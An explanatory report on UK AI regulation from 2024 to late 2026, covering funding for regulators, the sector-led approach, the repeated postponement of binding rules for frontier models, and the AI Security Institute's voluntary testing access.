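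Two awards account for just over £1 million. The nuclear regulator won £261,028 in a competition, about two and a half times the equal share in the example above. From September 2025 to March 2026, it planned to work with companies in a regulatory sandbox to study AI for reading weld images and sorting nuclear waste. The DRCF received £800,000 for a digital library where businesses could find the rules of its four member regulators in one place (DRCF, 2025). The government also backed an Ofgem tool to speed up approvals for clean energy projects, and Civil Aviation Authority work on using AI to analyse accident reports and bring drones into use faster.

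Most of this money would help companies adopt AI or help regulators use it themselves. Peter Kyle, then science secretary, said the aim was "smart regulation" and not "cutting safety corners", and the nuclear project could improve safety. In February 2024 the government had suggested that the £10 million might pay for new technical tools for examining AI systems, but none of these projects is clearly meant to catch companies that use AI badly.

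### Regulators' capacity in 2025 and 2026

Labour kept the sector-led model for most uses of AI. Whittaker's *Governance of AI* reports that in January 2025 it told the Commons committee that existing regulators were "best placed" to apply rules in the contexts they knew. It also promised money for regulators' AI capabilities and confirmed that DSIT had set up the Central AI Risk Function. The technology minister Feryal Clark repeated the policy that July, saying regulators should deal with most AI systems "at the point of use" (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)).

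In January 2026 the new government also wrote to 19 regulators asking for AI plans, as ministers had done in 2024, but this time it wanted a progress report every year, according to the UK government's *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation* (2026). Annual reports should make it harder for a regulator to publish a plan and then neglect it. In 2024 ministers had asked about risks and missing skills, but now they asked how regulators would support safe AI innovation. The 19 did not include the Equality and Human Rights Commission, Ofcom or the nuclear regulator, all of which had published plans in 2024.

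A week after the government published the letter, officials from Ofcom and the ICO and the chair of the Equality and Human Rights Commission gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reported that the hearing pointed to a need for closer cooperation and more funding, and that the regulators warned that legal powers alone would not be enough. Public bodies nearly always want bigger budgets, so their evidence calls for some caution, but it fits what Dawes had said before the 2024 election and what DSIT had admitted about uneven skills.

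Some regulators made progress. The FCA set up a sandbox with the chipmaker Nvidia that gives firms data and technical help to experiment with AI, and the MHRA opened a second phase of its own sandbox for medical AI, including assistants that suggest diagnoses. In July 2026 the FCA published a review of AI in retail finance, though only after MPs had criticised regulators, according to Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026). The FCA's own fee income probably helped it do this much.

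In September 2026, nearly three years after DSIT started to build the central function, the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that there was still no single body coordinating AI regulation. It warned that people harmed by AI would be left without redress. It also objected that powerful developers could pass liability on to businesses using their systems, even though those businesses are often less able to spot a fault. DSIT had illustrated this gap in the law with Ms Smith's case.

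## Why were binding rules for the most capable AI models put off?

The government put off binding requirements because it did not think it understood the risks well enough to write good ones. It hoped voluntary agreements with developers would be enough in the meantime, but never claimed they would be a permanent solution. In its February 2024 response, it made a fairly strong argument for regulating the developers of highly capable general-purpose AI, then gave reasons not to do it yet. The Labour government that followed had still not introduced a bill to regulate them by early December 2026.

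### One model, many regulators

Regulating AI according to its use works for software that reads weld images in a nuclear plant, but less well for a model that can summarise medical notes, screen job applications and write computer code. The UK government gave the example of a biased model running automated processes in both healthcare and recruitment. Its bias could lead to discrimination in both services, and their separate regulators might both miss the common cause.

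Existing law applied to developers in some cases. Competition and consumer law applied throughout the supply chain, and the medicines regulator could have unsafe devices taken off the market. But the government admitted in its response that many regulators struggled to enforce their rules against the people who design and train the most powerful models. Some laws also apply only to companies based in the UK, so they would not have helped Ms Smith against an overseas developer.

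The government concluded that developers of the most capable general-purpose models had the least clear legal responsibilities, although their systems posed some of the greatest potential risks. It was less worried about powerful models with one specialised use, because an existing regulator was more likely to cover them.

### Which models, and what duties?

DSIT wanted any future rules to apply only to the few companies making the most powerful general-purpose models. It proposed identifying these models by compute, the amount of calculation used to train them, and by capability benchmarking, which tests what they can do in areas where high ability would be dangerous. Compute is easy to measure, and developers can estimate it before training begins, but it doesn't directly measure danger. Benchmarks come closer to doing so but can miss abilities nobody thought to test.

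The response said that the two together could predict capabilities reasonably well "at least for the time being". Donelan explained that caution the same day at the Communications and Digital Committee's *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024) hearing, saying that better algorithms might one day matter more than compute, and that developers might train models across many smaller sites instead of one large one. Either change would let a dangerous model fall below a fixed compute threshold. DSIT therefore wanted "dynamic thresholds" that it could adjust as the technology changed.

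Companies above the threshold might have had to disclose what data they trained on, manage risks in a set way, meet corporate governance standards, or act against misuse and bias. DSIT left open whether some capabilities should trigger limits on open release (publishing a model for anyone to download) and when it might be necessary to pause a model's development. It promised expert discussion papers on these questions but gave no date for a bill.

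### The conditions for a law

In its response, the government acknowledged the weakness of voluntary measures. Companies were competing hard to release more capable systems, and their commercial interests might not always match the public good. If more firms learned to build such systems, voluntary agreements would become much harder to manage. The government expected that every country would eventually need to legislate, "once understanding of risk has matured".

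Computer Weekly reported that the government thought voluntary measures "would likely be" inadequate to the risk from the most advanced capabilities. The response was a little more guarded, saying that this "could be the case" if capabilities kept growing exponentially. The difference matters, because the government had not yet judged voluntary measures inadequate. Before legislating, it would have to decide that:

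- existing protections were no longer adequate
- it had found measures that would reduce the risks in a targeted way
- it could not be confident that all the relevant companies would carry out their voluntary commitments effectively
- existing legal powers could not deal with the risks
- the new rules would significantly reduce risk without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

Most of these are sensible questions before passing a law. But the response set no date for answering them and no measure of failure, and it left the judgement entirely to ministers. The third condition looks easy to meet, since one uncooperative developer might be enough. The last is much harder, because a government can rarely be confident about the effects of a new kind of rule until somebody has tried it. Ministers could have argued in 2024 that the conditions were nearly met, or waited indefinitely if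 they did not want to legislate.

### Promises in place of law

Before the Bletchley summit, Donelan wrote to seven leading AI companies and asked them to publish their safety policies, and all seven did. DSIT also published a guide to nine safety practices, including testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and giving outsiders a way to report faults. Donelan told MPs that people could now compare the companies' policies, which she hoped would raise standards. However, no regulator could penalise a company for ignoring its own policy.

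The AI Seoul summit of May 2024, which Griffith mentioned to MPs only in passing, produced more specific promises. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, agreed to publish frameworks describing the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. This was an advance on publishing a general policy, but each company set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had crossed them.

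The AI Safety Institute was meant to provide an independent check on advanced models. Its staff would test them before and after release, study how to make them safer and share their findings with other governments. The response stated that the Institute was "not a regulator" and would not certify any system as safe, because the available tests might not justify doing so. If it found a dangerous ability, it would discuss remedies with the developer and alert other parts of government, but it could not order a company to hand over a model, fix a fault or delay a release.

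Developers had pledged to give the Institute priority access, and Donelan called the agreement on testing before release a "landmark". But Politico reported in April 2024 that several leading developers had still not let the Institute test new models before launch. Later that year, the Institute tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, so the voluntary system could work when companies cooperated.

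### Was it reasonable to wait?

Donelan gave her fullest defence on 13 December 2023, in evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. She said that no country had "a full handle on exactly what the risks are", and that the government needed to understand the technology before it could legislate properly. This was a good argument at the time, because the Institute was only weeks old and few people outside the companies had tested the most advanced models in depth. A law written then might have focused on the wrong dangers.

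Donelan also said that new models would arrive within six months, whereas a British law takes about a year on average, so the government had acted faster by setting up the Institute to test models. That justifies creating the Institute first, but the government could have prepared a bill while the Institute got to work. On Donelan's figures, perhaps two generations of models would appear between a decision to legislate and the resulting Act. A government that waits for clear evidence of danger before starting to legislate will have no new powers during that period.

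At the Lords hearing on 6 February 2024 she added that the government did not want to "bind our hands" with a law that was out of date before it took effect. Her worry about detailed technical rules was well founded, given her comments about compute at the same hearing. But a short Act could avoid much of the problem by requiring developers to allow testing and leaving the thresholds to secondary legislation, which ministers can change without a new Act. DSIT's dynamic thresholds would have suited such a law.

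The economic argument was that early rules could stifle innovation and send investment elsewhere. Donelan pointed to EU member states' worries about the AI Act. Yet Sifted's *AI startups stay cool as UK signals binding safety requirements* reported that British start-ups were calm about the prospect of targeted rules. Most were probably not building models large enough to be covered, and a start-up that builds on someone else's model might welcome a law that holds the developer responsible for the model's faults. The few large developers had more to lose, and DSIT needed their cooperation for its testing programme.

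The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that studies extreme risks, welcomed the response's analysis but disagreed with its conclusion about timing. It warned of "unnecessary delays" and urged the government to move quickly on new legislation. It also pointed out that when regulators cannot reach developers, smaller companies further down the chain may carry an undue share of the burden, which is a particularly awkward objection to a policy presented as pro-innovation.

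### A warning against too much caution

Unlike some other critics, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee thought the government was too focused on extreme risks. The committee had just published a report on large language models, and its chair, Baroness Stowell, told Donelan that the government's attention had shifted too far towards "the high end of safety issues". The committee wanted more effort on opportunities and near-term risks. Stowell recalled that much of the technology industry's talk in 2023 had been about a "robot apocalypse".

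Donelan rejected the criticism. She said safety and opportunity were "two sides of the same coin", because people would not use AI they did not trust. She thought one of the biggest risks was that the public might become too scared to adopt AI at all.

The committee's report advised against extensive new laws aimed only at language models, because the technology was uncertain and the market was moving quickly. But it also called for mandatory safety tests on high-risk, high-impact models, and considered it naive to rely on voluntary commitments from a few firms. The peers were less worried than ministers about catastrophe in the near future, but keener on compulsory testing. Their report suggests that people could support a narrow testing duty without accepting the most frightening predictions about AI.

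### Pressure for a law in spring 2024

Labour offered the clearest alternative. Two days before the response came out, Peter Kyle, then shadow science secretary, told the BBC that Labour would replace the voluntary arrangement with a statutory one and require developers to share their test results with the government. This would have addressed the Institute's greatest weakness, although seeing a company's results is not the same as testing its model independently.

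Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, had already proposed wider rules in his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill of November 2023. It would have created an AI Authority to coordinate the existing regulators and look for gaps between them. Companies that developed or used AI would have had to appoint a responsible officer, and those training models would have had to give the Authority records of the third-party data they used. Most of the bill dealt with AI in general rather than the most capable models. The Lords passed it in May 2024 without government support, but it fell when Parliament closed for the general election. Holmes reintroduced it in March 2025, and it has not become law.

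In mid-April 2024 the Financial Times and Bloomberg reported that DSIT officials had begun work on legislation for the most powerful models. According to the Financial Times, it might require developers to share their algorithms with the government and show evidence of safety testing. The reports could be consistent with the February policy, in which the government had promised to keep developing proposals, and officials often draft laws that ministers never introduce. When her fellow Conservative Henry Smith asked Donelan about AI regulation in the Commons on 17 April, she did not announce a bill. The Conservatives lost office in July without publishing one, so the reports show at most that officials were preparing for a law.

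### Labour's pledge and its delays

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July repeated the aim in softer terms, but the government's programme included no named bill for it. Peter Kyle, by then science secretary, said in November that legislation would follow in 2025.

The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill, which was narrowly about testing, partly to stay in step with President Trump's administration. In June it reported that Kyle was planning a broader bill for the next parliamentary session, which would also cover copyright. Copyright is one of the most contentious subjects in technology policy, so adding it was unlikely to speed up the legislation.

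American policy had also changed since the response was written. DSIT had cited mandatory reporting in the United States as an early sign that countries were moving towards binding rules, but in January 2025 Trump revoked the order that required it. The prediction that all countries would eventually legislate may still prove correct, but a British government that wanted to align with Washington now had a reason to wait, regardless of how well the risks were understood.

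By September 2026 the government was again saying that the old framework might not be enough. *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying that "we should not assume" existing rules would always suffice as capabilities developed. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks. A month later, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described the government as struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address, much the same questions DSIT had asked in February 2024.

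### The position in December 2026

The Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, now has more than 100 technical specialists. Its access to models still depends on goodwill. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement on 12 October, the AI minister told MPs that the government had spent recent weeks working with developers and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release (Narayan, 2026). He confirmed that the Institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, among others. A legal right to test models would have made this effort unnecessary, at least where British law could reach the developer.

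The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar view in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. It found that the UK had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI. Among the ten gaps it listed, the UK had no legal powers to obtain models, no compulsory reporting of incidents and no power to stop a release. The committee warned that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee that a company would act when its own safety assessment differed from the government's. It recommended targeted legislation and a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

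Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a new frontier AI law on 6 December. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, reports that he also opposed making independent tests before release a legal duty. He feared that Britain could lose access to the most advanced models if it passed a law, and some officials feared that the Institute could lose early access to American models if a new regulator were created. Reynolds said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear, according to Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026) reports that he described Britain as relying on sector-based oversight, so this part of the 2024 approach remains in place.

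The government has nevertheless sought some power over AI developers through another bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In October it tabled a clause that, according to Elle Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and punish those that refused. The clause could cover a developer if, for example, an energy company relied on its model. Smith opposes the clause and describes its reach in broad terms, but even on that reading it is based on the security of essential services and would not create a general duty to submit powerful models for testing. The bill was not yet law when Reynolds spoke. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reported that the Lords were due to consider Commons amendments on 7 December.

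Donelan wanted to wait until the government understood the risks, whereas Reynolds doubts that Britain could impose rules on foreign developers even if it did. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons committee, replied that Parliament could still set terms for AI sold in Britain. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. Losing access to models is therefore a real risk, but the UK had no frontier AI law, and the rate in the EU, which has one, was only four percentage points higher.
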